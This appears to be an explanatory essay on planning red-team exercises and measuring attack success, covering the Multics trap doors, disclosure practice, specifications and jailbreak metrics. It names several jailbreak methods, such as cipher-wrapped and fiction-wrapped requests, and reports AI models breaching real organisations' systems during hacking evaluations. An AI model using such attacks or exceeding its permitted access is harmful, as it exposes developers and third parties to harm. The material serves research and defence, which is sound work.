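# Designing red-team attack programmes, and whether publishing attack plans makes the attacked system stronger

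## Red teams, attack plans and the ways they are published

A red team is a group of people, or a piece of software, that attacks a system, with permission, to find out how it fails. Armies, intelligence agencies, software companies and AI developers all use red teams. An attack programme is an organised series of such attacks. An attack plan is the document that sets out what the team will attack, the kinds of method it will use, and what will count as success. People in the field have argued since at least the 1970s about how much of a plan and its results others should see.

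One of the best-documented early exercises is the US Air Force's attack on Multics, a Honeywell operating system that let many people share one large computer. In the early 1970s the Air Force's data centre in the Pentagon wanted a single machine to serve users at every level of clearance, and a February 1972 study identified Multics as a candidate. The Air Force proposed a project to make it more secure. Honeywell declined, saying Multics was already secure enough, so the Air Force set out to produce evidence that it wasn't. Two of its officers attacked the system and reported their results in June 1974. Karger and Schell (2002) looked back on their attack in *Thirty Years Later*.

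Karger and Schell debugged their attack programs on a Multics machine at an Air Force site in Rome, New York, before running them on the one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They also erased their traces from the record of when files had changed. They then tried to plant trap doors, hidden ways past the protection, to see whether quality assurance would catch them and whether Honeywell would ship them to customers. A trap door in the older model, the 645, never reached customers because Honeywell was phasing that machine out. Honeywell did distribute another, planted in the development system for the 645's successor, the 6180, to the processor in the Pentagon's basement. Karger and Schell had disarmed it, so it could do no harm unless someone changed one instruction. Their report hinted at it briefly, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, when it returned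 an odd error during a security audit at General Motors.

The two officers concluded that nobody could certify Multics as secure, though it was better than its contemporaries and adequate where every user held a Secret or Top Secret clearance. The Air Force got its security project after all, and the improved version earned a Class B2 government security rating in 1985. This account comes from the attackers, and Honeywell might have told it differently.

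### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets an attack succeed. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count bugs, weaknesses and mere behaviours as vulnerabilities if they let someone violate the system's security policy. Most vulnerabilities are accidental, but a trap door is one planted on purpose. An exploit is a working procedure or program that uses a vulnerability, such as the programs that Karger and Schell debugged at Rome. A patch is a change to the software, often only a few lines long, that removes the vulnerability.

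A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a generative AI model to produce content its developer's safety policy forbids. A safeguard is any measure the developer takes against such misuse, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, or monitoring accounts for suspicious use. A safeguard can leave the underlying weakness in place and only make it harder for an attacker to reach.

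Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. They cite adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that an image classifier misreads them. Researchers have studied these for over a decade and made little progress. Ordinary computing also has weaknesses that are hard to fix. Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors, has no general patch, so the industry fixes particular exploits where it can and makes the rest harder to carry out.

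The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Attackers can then study the whole model for as long as they like, and the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

### What sets a red-team exercise apart

People often confuse red teaming with penetration testing, which is closely related. Penetration testers search a defined part of a system for ways in and measure the risk that each one poses. A red team starts from an adversary and asks what that adversary would do, which may have little to do with the code. Singh and colleagues distinguish the two by breadth, since a red team looks at people and procedures as well as technology. The Multics exercise fits that description. A test confined to the operating system would have found flaws in it, but would not have shown that Honeywell would deliver an outsider's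 trap door to the Pentagon. The US Defense Science Board's *The Cyber Operations Readiness Triad (CORT)* (2001) drew a similar distinction, listing vulnerability assessments, vulnerability evaluations and red teaming as separate activities.

In a fixed benchmark, every system gets the same questions and is scored by the same rule, so the scores are comparable. Red teamers give up that comparability by adapting each attempt to the system's earlier responses.

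An auditor compares a system, or the organisation that runs it, with a stated standard and reports the differences. Auditors do not have to break anything, though they sometimes find what attackers have left behind, as happened at General Motors.

These distinctions are loose in practice, most of all in AI. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 defined AI red-teaming as organised testing that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. Much penetration testing and some benchmark work would fit that definition. Security professionals have complained about how broadly the term is used. One told Singh and colleagues that his community gets "really salty" when people call tests of fairness or transparency red-teaming.

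The research literature has split along the same line. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 69 papers about red teams in computer security and 99 about red teams for AI. None of the security papers recorded a team exploiting an AI component, while all of the AI papers did. But none of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, when a team and the system's owner settle what the exercise is for. That gap is striking, although the count measures reporting rather than practice, since a team can agree its terms and leave them out of the write-up.

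### Where the practice came from

The "red" in "red team" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussians and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, which ran military simulations for the US government, used red for the Soviet Union. A red team is useful only if the organisers let it win. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, lists the Japanese navy's war game of May 1942 among its examples of failed red teaming in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003). The presiding admiral set aside umpires' rulings that went against his side. When someone asked how the carrier force would respond to enemy carriers on its flank, the answer was vague, and American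 carriers appeared there at Midway the next month.

Red teaming in computer security was under way by 1974, although Majumdar and colleagues start its history with the US National Security Agency in the 1980s. Karger and Schell, writing in 1974, could already cite penetrations of IBM's OS/360 and of GCOS, another large operating system, and they used the term "tiger team" for experts who test a system's security controls. They also recognised that such a team can show that vulnerabilities exist but cannot prove that there are none.

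The term "red team" has come to cover more than attackers. The Defense Science Board uses it for teams that play the adversary, and also for devil's advocates and panels of independent advisers. Attack plans in the ordinary sense are written by the teams that play the adversary.

### What, when and to whom

People who favour or oppose "publishing the attack plan" may have different acts in mind, so it helps to ask what someone publishes, when, and to whom.

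The content can be any of the following, alone or together:

- The threat model and the success criteria. A threat model states who the assumed attacker is, what they want, and what access, knowledge and resources they have. For Multics the attackers were professionals, in the first place foreign spies. A success criterion is the rule, fixed in advance, that decides whether an attack worked.
- The finding, meaning that a vulnerability exists and perhaps roughly where. The hint about the 6180 was barely that.
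- The method, in enough detail for a skilled reader to rebuild the attack.
- A working exploit, which a reader has only to run. The 1974 report carried program listings in its appendices.
- The results, such as how many attempts succeeded, or an overall verdict.

A description of an attack can be far from a working exploit and still help both people building the attack and people defending against it. In 1974 Karger and Schell described, but did not build, a trap door in a compiler, the program that translates source code into something a machine can run. The compiler could insert trap doors into the operating system. It could also recognise when it was compiling itself, so its own trap door would survive from one version to the next. Ken Thompson later built one into an early version of UNIX and described it in his 1984 Turing Award paper, crediting an "unknown Air Force document". The published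 idea also led US officials to require a strictly controlled compiler for their highest security rating.

Results can also be published without supporting evidence. A Honeywell press release, which ended up in a Phoenix newspaper, claimed that the Air Force had found some problems in Multics, that they were all fixed, and that the Air Force now "certified" its security. Karger and Schell say that the release was false and that nobody had cleared it for publication, but newspaper readers who saw only the claim could not have known this.

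Publication can come before the test, after the test but before a fix, or after the fix. Before the test, only the plan exists, with the threat model, the criteria and perhaps the methods the team intends to try. The last two options assume that a fix will arrive. Sometimes the owner retires the system instead, as Honeywell did with the 645. If nobody knows how to remove an AI weakness, the wait might never end. Sinha and colleagues want the owners of AI systems to let red teams publish vulnerabilities after a grace period, and suggest that unpatchable ones may need longer timelines and coordination among more parties.

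The audience for an attack plan can be the defender alone, a restricted group, or everyone. The defender may be more than one developer. Researchers who had found a way to extract training data from a language model reported it to OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Sinha and colleagues think that better coordination might have prevented this. On that view, the report should have gone to every developer whose models might share the flaw, although a larger group would find it harder to keep the attack secret.

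Sharing findings only within a restricted group creates the risk of leaks. The Defense Science Board lists leaking findings to outsiders among the typical ways in which red teams fail, because teams that do so lose the confidence of decision-makers. Yet the same board describes published criticism of US missile defence, including an analysis of Patriot intercepts by the MIT professor Theodore Postol, as "free red teaming". Both kinds of disclosure reach the public, but they differ in who publishes and what the publisher has promised. A red team and its host can settle this beforehand in the rules of engagement, the agreed limits on what the team may do. The board also mentions a team made up entirely of British citizens, whose job was to learn what they could about US missile defence from foreign sources and unclassified American ones. Using such a team is one way to find out how much is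 already publicly known.

Five kinds of content, three moments and three audiences make 45 combinations. Some are impossible, since nobody can publish a finding before the test that produces it, but people can agree or disagree about many of the others.

According to Singh and colleagues, "white hat" security hackers in the 1990s worked openly with companies to strengthen their systems, while "gray hats" posted vulnerabilities to public mailing lists such as Bugtraq to press companies into repairing them. Publishing the details to everyone at once, without waiting for a fix, is called full disclosure. Both groups could agree that the company should hear of the flaw, but a white hat could reject full disclosure and favour coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately first.

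Multics is a second case. In 1974 Karger and Schell complained that managers of penetrated systems rarely release the details, and argued that concealment does not deter a sophisticated attacker and can delay a proper solution. Their report covers the older 645 at length and the 6180 only briefly. This may be because the 6180 arrived too late for the main study, but the imbalance could also be defended as a deliberate choice. A manager might accept publication of every detail about a machine that is being retired and still object to the same detail about a trap door in a system at the Pentagon.

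Before an attack, the owner of a system needs to work out how to specify the programme, what should count as success, what a success or a failure would show, and how much to tell the defenders. Once there are results, the owner needs to consider whether keeping an attack secret protects anyone, and whether attackers or defenders gain more if it becomes public. There are also the questions of how long a finder should wait before publishing and how much detail they should withhold. Finally, the answers people worked out for software with patches may not apply to AI models, where there may be no patch to wait for.

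## Writing down the attack programme before it starts

Before anyone attacks, the red team and the system's owner should agree in writing on what the exercise is for and how they will run it. This is the pre-engagement stage that was missing from the AI papers that Sinha and colleagues counted. It produces a specification containing the attack plan and the accompanying permissions, limits and duties.

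Computer security has had a standard form for much of this since at least 2008, when Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues published a template for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*. The template has entries for scope, schedule, permitted activity, data handling and the signatures of accountable people. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, an essay from the AI Research Center, adapts the idea to AI systems.

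### The parts of a specification

The specification starts by naming a decision and the person who will make it. A company might want to know whether to launch a product, whether to believe a supplier's claim about its safeguards, or where to look for unforeseen failures. Each question calls for different testers and a different amount of access. If nobody names the decision, the team can write an impressive report that no one has to act on.

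The team can also choose the wrong method. In a NIST pilot that ran from December 2024 to January 2025, 51 red teamers tried to make AI applications reveal protected information. NIST ran separate field tests to study conditions closer to ordinary use. An owner who wants to know how often ordinary customers will encounter a failure needs a field test, because a successful attack shows only that someone could trigger the failure.

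The team should next record exactly which system it will attack. For an AI product, this includes the version, the developer's standing instructions, the filters, the memory, the documents the system can look up, and the tools it can use. If a team finds twenty jailbreaks with the filters off, nobody can say how many would work on the product that customers get. A clean result can also mislead if the tested version could not send email and the released one can. Most of the Multics report described a machine that Honeywell was already replacing, and AI developers replace their systems much faster. If a supplier won't disclose a component, the essay recommends recording the gap as a limitation and not assuming what fills it.

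The threat model determines which attackers the testers should imitate. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a bank that hires people to break into its vault. The bank might give them lockpicks and rope if it fears burglars, or personnel files if it fears con artists, in which case lockpicks would only make the staff suspicious. A team with the wrong equipment may fail to open the vault, and the bank will then think it is safer than it is.

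Software for red teaming has the same problem, because each tool suits some attackers better than others. A CSET researcher who examined 23 such tools and related resources gives the example of a tool that tricks an AI office assistant into emailing out confidential data. Testing with that tool reveals little about whether the assistant might destroy the company's infrastructure while working for an honest user. A team that skips the threat model ends up testing for whatever threats the toolmaker had in mind.

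The team then needs a budget and a level of access that fit the assumed attacker. Testers might have only a chat window or the model's weights, and they might have an hour or half a year. A report that nobody broke the system means little without those facts. Who the testers are also matters. Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli (2024), in *Red Teaming AI*, imagine a healthcare chatbot attacked by a competitor's engineers, an academic lab, or advocates for underserved patients, and expect that each group would find different faults.

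Rules of engagement limit what testers may do and, under the definition in NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, also give them authority to carry out defined activities without asking for further permission. Testers who lack that authority must ask at every step or risk breaking the law. If the rules set no limits, testers have to guess whether they may touch live services, open accounts or keep personal data. The system's owner can set these limits and still leave the choice of methods to the testers. If the owner scripts every prompt instead, the testers can become predictable, which is an objection some people raise to having rules.

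Much of a test's value depends on its logs. The team should keep every attempt, successful or not, with the system's version and settings, because a screenshot of a harmful answer can leave out the earlier turns of the conversation and the attempts that failed. Summary scores are easier to compare than raw logs, which can be too long to read in full, but nobody can check a score without the logs behind it. Dangerous details can go in a restricted annex.

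A stopping rule has to cover both emergencies and the ordinary end of the test. In an emergency, testers may come across personal data or find that their sealed environment is not sealed. The specification should name someone with the power to halt the exercise. It should also say whether testers may keep exploring a serious finding or must wait, so that the choice isn't left to whoever is running the test at that moment. The test should ordinarily end after a fixed number of attempts or on a fixed date, because a team that can stop whenever it likes can keep going until it gets the result it wants.

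The last entry names who must act on the findings, by when, and how someone will check the repair. An engineer who blocks one harmful prompt may leave many variants working, so the check needs new attacks. The person responsible also needs the authority to act. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues note in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) that a company's own red team may never recommend blocking a release because of conflicts of interest, while outsiders who would recommend it often cannot block the release themselves.

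### What a survey of AI exercises found

Feffer and colleagues reviewed six red-teaming exercises on generative AI and 104 research papers, and found no agreement on scope, structure or how to judge the results. The exercises covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and several models tested at a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON.

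Some organisations had a specific aim, such as finding risks to national security, but broad aims, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, were more common. Organisers hoped a broad aim would produce varied attacks, but testers with little time sometimes kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce. Crowdworkers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two exercises continued for six or seven months before release. The type of attacker also varied between research papers. In some, the attacker was a person who could only type prompts, and in others, a person who could tamper with the training data.

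Reporting was just as uneven. Three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and only one led to a full public set of attacks, containing 38,961 attacks. None of the reports gave a complete cost.

All six exercises turned up problem behaviour, including some that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. None led the developers to withhold the model. They may have fixed what mattered, but they published so little about the fixes that Feffer and colleagues often could not tell. If the developers had written down beforehand which findings would delay a release, an outsider could at least have compared the decision with the rule. The sample is small, and because it comes from public reports, the companies may have had such rules and kept them private.

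Feffer and colleagues turned their findings into a bank of questions to answer before, during and after an exercise. Some experts see value in going further. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank possible work on AI security. Writing specifications for top-tier red teaming came second for cost-effectiveness but missed the top ten for importance. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming, and Irregular's researchers helped to design the interviews and the workshop. The authors disclose this and had independent reviewers look for bias, but I would put more weight on the ranking if it came from people with no commercial interest in the result.

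### How much the instructions matter

Testers also need instructions, and organisers often treat these as an afterthought. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, set out to measure how much they change the results. They began by collecting 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated. The instructions varied along thirteen dimensions:

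- how specific the area of risk is
- length
- examples
- definitions of harm
- the expertise required of testers
- the target and how testers reach it
- what testers may and may not do
- each participant's role
- how someone evaluates the attacks
- the format for reports
- limits on time and resources
- whether testers work at the same time
- incentives

Testers' instructions ranged from little more than "make the AI behave badly" to a taxonomy of harms with criteria for each category.

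The researchers then ran a simulation using five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. An AI model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. For each version, another run of the same model wrote 100 attacks, refined them and tried them on five target models. That made 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results. A separate AI model judged every response. The attacker, the refinement method and the judge stayed the same throughout.

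| What varied in the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm: low, medium, high | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Length: short, medium, long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| Worked examples: with, without | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm: with, without | 15.1%, 18.7% |

The effect of detail varied by type of harm, which the averages don't show. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, attacks succeeded steadily less often as the instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, the success rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. One explanation for the fall is that a well-guarded model refuses a request that names a severe physical harm outright, but may comply with a vaguer one.

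Feffer and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to compare the influence of these choices. A typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and a typical change of target model by about 1.31. Those factors would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21% respectively, so the choice of harm mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. This is partly to be expected, because asking for a different harm changes the test itself, not just its wording.

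The evidence on wording is weaker. The researchers assigned the kind of harm and the level of detail, but they only observed length, examples and definitions in the existing texts. Whether a text had examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals it came from, so for those two features the 20,812 results only compare five documents, which differ in many other ways. The evidence on length is also weak, because short instructions did better than long ones after the researchers adjusted for the other differences. All the attackers were AI models, so human testers might respond differently. The main patterns reappeared when the researchers used a stronger model as the attacker, and again when they used it as the target.

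Even so, the results are a good reason to attach the instructions to the specification word for word. A developer who wanted a low attack success rate could get one by rewording the instructions, perhaps unintentionally. Some organisers withhold their instructions for fear of misuse. Feffer and colleagues suggest these organisers could describe the text along the thirteen dimensions instead.

### Registering the plan

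A written plan does little good if its authors can quietly change it after seeing the results. Researchers in medicine and psychology guard against this by preregistration, depositing the plan in a time-stamped repository before they collect data. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) offers a version of preregistration for AI evaluations, including red teaming.

Their protocol has six phases: goals, evaluation design, project plan, data collection, analysis, and conclusions. The team registers its plan after the third phase. After the sixth, it files a report alongside the plan and explains every departure from it. The team can make the registration public, keep it private, or share it only with a regulator or a trusted third party. A red team can therefore commit to a plan without showing it to the people whose system it will attack.

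Carro and colleagues allow changes to the plan, since a pilot run may expose a fault in the set-up or early data may call for a different analysis. They accept any deviation that the team can explain clearly, and they welcome unplanned exploration if the team labels it in the report. That seems right for discoveries but a little generous for scoring, since a motivated team can explain almost anything. A stricter rule would accept a change to the scoring only if the team made it before seeing the results it affects, or reports the score with and without the change.

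An example from Carro and colleagues shows why the timing matters. They rewrote an earlier study as if it had followed the protocol. In that study, Casper and colleagues had searched for prompts that made OpenAI's GPT-3 produce false statements. The rewritten version sets a target of raising the share of false statements from the usual 30% to above 70%, and the study reached 74%. But Casper and colleagues had not registered a plan, and Carro and colleagues filled in the form after the results were out, so readers cannot tell whether 70% was ever a target that the study might have missed.

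The plan also called for "some diversity" in the prompts but gave no way to measure it. The successful prompts were mostly about American politics and Russia, and Carro and colleagues doubted whether the study had met that part of its aim.

Registration takes work, and the paper advises against using the protocol for tests with very short timelines, purely exploratory work and routine tests with settled methods. A good deal of red teaming is exploratory, but a team could explore first without a registered plan, then register one to test what it found.

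### A one-page plan for a refund assistant

Suppose an online shop has an AI assistant that answers customers' questions and can issue refunds. Carro and colleagues include a customer-service agent among their examples, but the plan there covers how accurately the agent answers and at what cost, and nobody is trying to cheat it. A red-team plan for the shop could look like this:

| Part | Entry |
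|---|---|
| Decision and owner | Whether to let the assistant issue refunds of up to $100 without staff approval from 1 March. The head of customer operations decides. |
| System | Build 14, with the same instructions, filters, order lookup and refund tool as the planned release. It runs in a copy of the shop with invented customers and a payment system that moves no money. |
| Threat model | A customer with an ordinary account and one genuine order wants money that the shop does not owe. The customer can type anything and upload pictures. Dishonest staff and stolen accounts are out of scope. |
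| Access and budget | Six testers, two of them from the fraud team, use the chat window only. They have ten working days and at most 3,000 conversations. An appendix holds their instructions word for word. |
| Success criterion | The payment record shows a refund that the shop's written policy forbids. Two people from finance check each case. |
| Rules of engagement | Testers may lie, forge receipts and pose as other invented customers. They may not use the live shop, real personal data or the model supplier's other systems. Before the first attack, an engineer confirms that the copy cannot reach the live shop or any outside service except the model's host. |
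| Logging | The system saves every message, refund request and payment entry, with the time, the build number and the tester's name. |
| Stopping rule | Everyone stops if a real customer's data or a real payment appears, and only the head of security can restart the test. Otherwise it ends after 3,000 conversations or ten days, however many attacks have worked. |
| Action | Testers repeat each successful method ten times. If any method works three times or more, staff keep approving refunds. The payments engineer has two weeks to repair the fault, and testers then try new variants. |

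The weakest line is the threshold of three in ten. A method that works one time in ten would usually fall below it, but with a $100 refund, that method would earn a cheat an average of $10 per conversation, and each conversation costs little. The owner might lower the threshold, or keep it and limit the number of refunds per account. This choice is much easier to debate before anyone knows which option would delay the launch.

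Suppose that on the first morning of the test the assistant refuses every refund because someone forgot to load the order history. The team can fix the copy, note the change and start again. Suppose also that on day four a tester discovers that the assistant hands out gift vouchers, which the success criterion does not mention. The team should report this prominently as an unplanned finding and add vouchers to the next plan, but leave them out of the refund count.

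On day nine, with 40 forbidden refunds on record, someone proposes to ignore those under $5. Even if there is a sound business reason for this, anyone could have thought of it before the test, so the team should report the count both with and without the small refunds. The team also shouldn't switch to build 15 halfway through and report one combined figure, since that figure would describe neither build.

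### Attacks on people who had not agreed

A test can have most of these parts and still go badly wrong if the people being tested haven't agreed to it. In 2021 two researchers at the University of Minnesota, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, drew widespread criticism for a study of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system maintained by volunteers and companies. To find out whether a malicious contributor could slip in a vulnerability, they used invented names to send the maintainers small changes that looked like useful repairs but would have introduced flaws. They called these "hypocrite commits", a commit being a recorded change to the code. The maintainers had not agreed to take part. When the story spread that April, a senior maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, barred the university from contributing, and the researchers withdrew their paper.

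The study had much of a specification, including a believable attacker and a plain test of success, which was whether a maintainer would accept the change. It also had a stopping rule, because the researchers said they stepped in before any flawed change could enter the kernel. The university's ethics board had decided that the work was not research on human subjects, but the board did not run Linux and could not give permission on its behalf. The study was not red teaming because it lacked that permission.

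Wu and Lu could have asked a few senior people on the project to agree to the plan, set its limits and keep it secret. Those people would also have been the natural ones to act on the findings. Wu and Lu could fairly reply that a warning would have spoiled the test, because reviewers who expect a planted flaw look harder, but that only rules out telling the reviewers. As it was, the researchers took up people's time without their consent and had no one on the project waiting to use the results.

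In the second case, the people running the tests did not know that they were attacking anyone. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests of how well the models could hack. The tests should have run in isolated environments against fictional targets (Paganini, *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, 2026), but the test environment had a route to the internet.

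*Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Valverde, 2026) reports that Anthropic blames a configuration error and a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner, and denies that the models were deliberately trying to get out. The headline of *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) suggests an escape. If Anthropic's account is right, the failure was one of scope, because the environment did not enforce the boundary that Anthropic and its partner had in mind. The models could attack whatever they reached, on the assumption that everything within reach was fictional.

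Someone had to try to reach the internet from inside the environment before the first run, because a rule in the plan against attacking real organisations would not have closed the connection. The refund plan therefore gives that job to an engineer. The testers also could not rely on the attacker to notice the mistake. A human tester who ends up in a stranger's network can stop and telephone someone, but Paganini reports that the three models involved each behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real.

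The logs did prove useful, though late. Anthropic went back through its records after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports that a model could have reached the internet in 141,006 runs and got into someone's systems in six. A person reading 100 of those records at random would have had less than a one in 200 chance of opening one of the six. An automatic halt on any unexpected outside connection would have been a better safeguard. Anthropic could not have relied on the victims to raise the alarm either, since two of the three organisations had not noticed, according to Chan's headline.

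## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

The refund plan's success criterion is unusually easy to apply. An attack succeeds if money leaves the shop against the written policy, and two people from finance can check this in the payment record. Most teams that attack an AI model have only the model's reply, and someone has to decide whether it counts as a success. They usually summarise these decisions as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked.

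Researchers disagree about how to calculate an attack's success rate. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, divide the number of jailbroken responses by the number of inputs. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, say that published rates actually count goals. A goal is what the attacker wants, such as a guide to building a phishing website, and a team may try a hundred prompts to get it. If one of those prompts works, the success rate for that goal is 1% when counted by inputs and 100% when counted by goals.

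### A threat model with three parts

Chouldechova and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, take their approach from the social sciences, where researchers often have to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as how democratic a country is. They ask what an attack success rate is supposed to estimate. Their answer starts with a threat model in three parts:

- The true success criterion, written *s*, is a rule that settles, for any request and any response, whether the response is the kind of behaviour the team is looking for.
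- The distribution of goals, written *D*, covers which harmful requests matter and how much weight each one gets.
- The conditions, written *C*, cover what the attacker knows, what they can change and what resources they have.

The team also has to choose how to combine several attempts at one goal into a single verdict. Together, these choices define the quantity to estimate, the probability that an attack succeeds, which Chouldechova and colleagues write as α.

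The team estimates α by drawing up a list of test requests to represent the distribution of goals and using a judge to apply the success criterion. If the criterion is a company's usage policy, the true answer for each response is whatever careful experts on that policy would decide. The judge only approximates the criterion, often poorly. It may be a program that only checks whether the response contains a phrase such as "I cannot help". The judge's mistakes affect the measured rate.

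A criterion can also be precise but useless. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a team that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as a successful attack. Every judge would agree on the scores, but the scores would have nothing to do with safety.

A comparison between two attack success rates must meet two requirements. Conceptual coherence requires that the probabilities the rates estimate are worth comparing, and measurement validity requires that each rate is a good estimate of its own probability. Suppose a medical trial reports that 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one. If the first figure is for survival after two years and the second is for survival after three, the comparison is incoherent, however many patients took part. If both figures are for three-year survival but the clinic lost track of some deaths, the comparison is coherent but the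 measurement is invalid.

### One try against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues found a mistake in a well-known jailbreaking study equivalent to mixing up two-year and three-year survival in medical research. Huang and colleagues had compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. GCG searches for a string of odd characters to add to the request. Generation Exploitation, their own method, leaves the request alone and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests and GCG on 31%, and Huang and colleagues concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective.

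Generation Exploitation got more chances to succeed than GCG. GCG spent 500 steps improving its string, but the researchers then took only one response per request. For Generation Exploitation, they took eight responses at each of 49 settings and used a scoring model to pick the most promising of the 392. If a request has even a 1% chance of working each time, 392 independent tries will produce at least one success about 98% of the time. A fairer test would have counted GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its search had worked.

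Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether the settings mattered. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of the 49 settings. With one response per request, about 20% succeeded under nearly every setting. When they counted a request as a success if any of its 49 responses worked, the success rate rose as the settings became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but gave a small chance to others that had almost never worked. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but a request with a small chance of success on each try is much more likely to succeed at least once in 49 tries.

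In their last experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues tested plain requests without jailbreaks. An earlier evaluation by Chu and colleagues had given 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per request, but had tried the plain requests only once. The best method had a success rate of 88% on Llama 2 7B Chat, and most of the others stayed below 60%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request to the same model 50 times, with the randomness set high, the success rate was 83%. They used a different judge, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. Still, anyone claiming that a jailbreak works should first show that it beats sending the plain request 50 times.

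### How attempts add up

The success rate with one attempt per goal does not determine the rate with many. Suppose every attempt at every goal has an independent 2% chance of working. With one attempt per goal, the team will reach about 2% of its goals. With 100 attempts per goal, it will reach about 87%, because the chance that all 100 fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%. Now suppose that attempts at 2% of the goals always succeed and attempts at the other 98% always fail. The team will then reach 2% of its goals whether it makes one attempt per goal or 100.

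| Counting rule, with 100 attempts per goal | Every attempt has a 2% chance | 2% of goals always succeed, the rest never |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeed | 2% | 2% |
| Goals with at least one success | 87% | 2% |
| Goals where every attempt succeeds | almost 0% | 2% |

All three rules are in use. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) includes the first two among its formulas for the attack success rate, along with one that counts a goal as achieved if any of several variants of the attack works. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the strictest rule, which counts a goal only if every attempt succeeds.

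The right criterion for a successful attack depends on what the attacker needs. Someone who wants one set of instructions for a weapon needs only one attempt to succeed, while someone who wants to run a scam service on a jailbroken model needs a method that works nearly every time.

Real goals fall between the two columns. If half of the goals had a 4% chance per attempt and the other half had none, the one-attempt rate would still be 2%, and 100 attempts would reach about 49% of goals. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore gives every goal its own probability of success. To estimate those probabilities, a team has to repeat attempts on each goal and record each goal's results separately, because the same 2% average could mean that 100 attempts reach 2%, 49% or 87% of goals. The arithmetic also assumes that attempts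 are independent, which they aren't if the attacker learns from each failure.

Changing the number of tries can reverse a ranking. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 harmful requests. One attack, DeepInception, wraps the request in layers of science fiction, and another has the model rewrite the request until it stops refusing. On one model, Vicuna, DeepInception had a 32% success rate with one response per request, while the rewriting attack had a 64% success rate with up to 25. When the researchers allowed both attacks five responses per request, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. They also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

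Most attacks also have settings, and someone has to decide which ones count. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested PAIR, an attack in which one model keeps improving prompts aimed at another. They ran it with each of the three sets of instructions that its inventors had published. The best set succeeded on 69% of requests, and at least one of the three succeeded on 88%. Some of that gain may come from having three tries, so a fair comparison would run the best set three times.

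Their second case, bijection learning, is more extreme. This attack teaches the model a simple cipher and then asks the harmful question in that cipher. Across 36 settings on the model Mistral-7B, the average success rate was 16%, the best single setting reached 81%, and each of the 100 requests succeeded under at least one setting. A paper could report any of these three results as the attack's success rate. In the setting that reached 81%, the cipher left all 26 letters unchanged, so the attack was a plain request preceded by a worked example. The average mostly reflects how poorly the attack did with ciphers that did change letters.

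### When the requests are harmless

A coherent comparison can still mismeasure attack success if some of the test requests are harmless. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to break AI companies' usage policies, and models complied with 31% to 52% of them on the first try, with no jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were innocent, including one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

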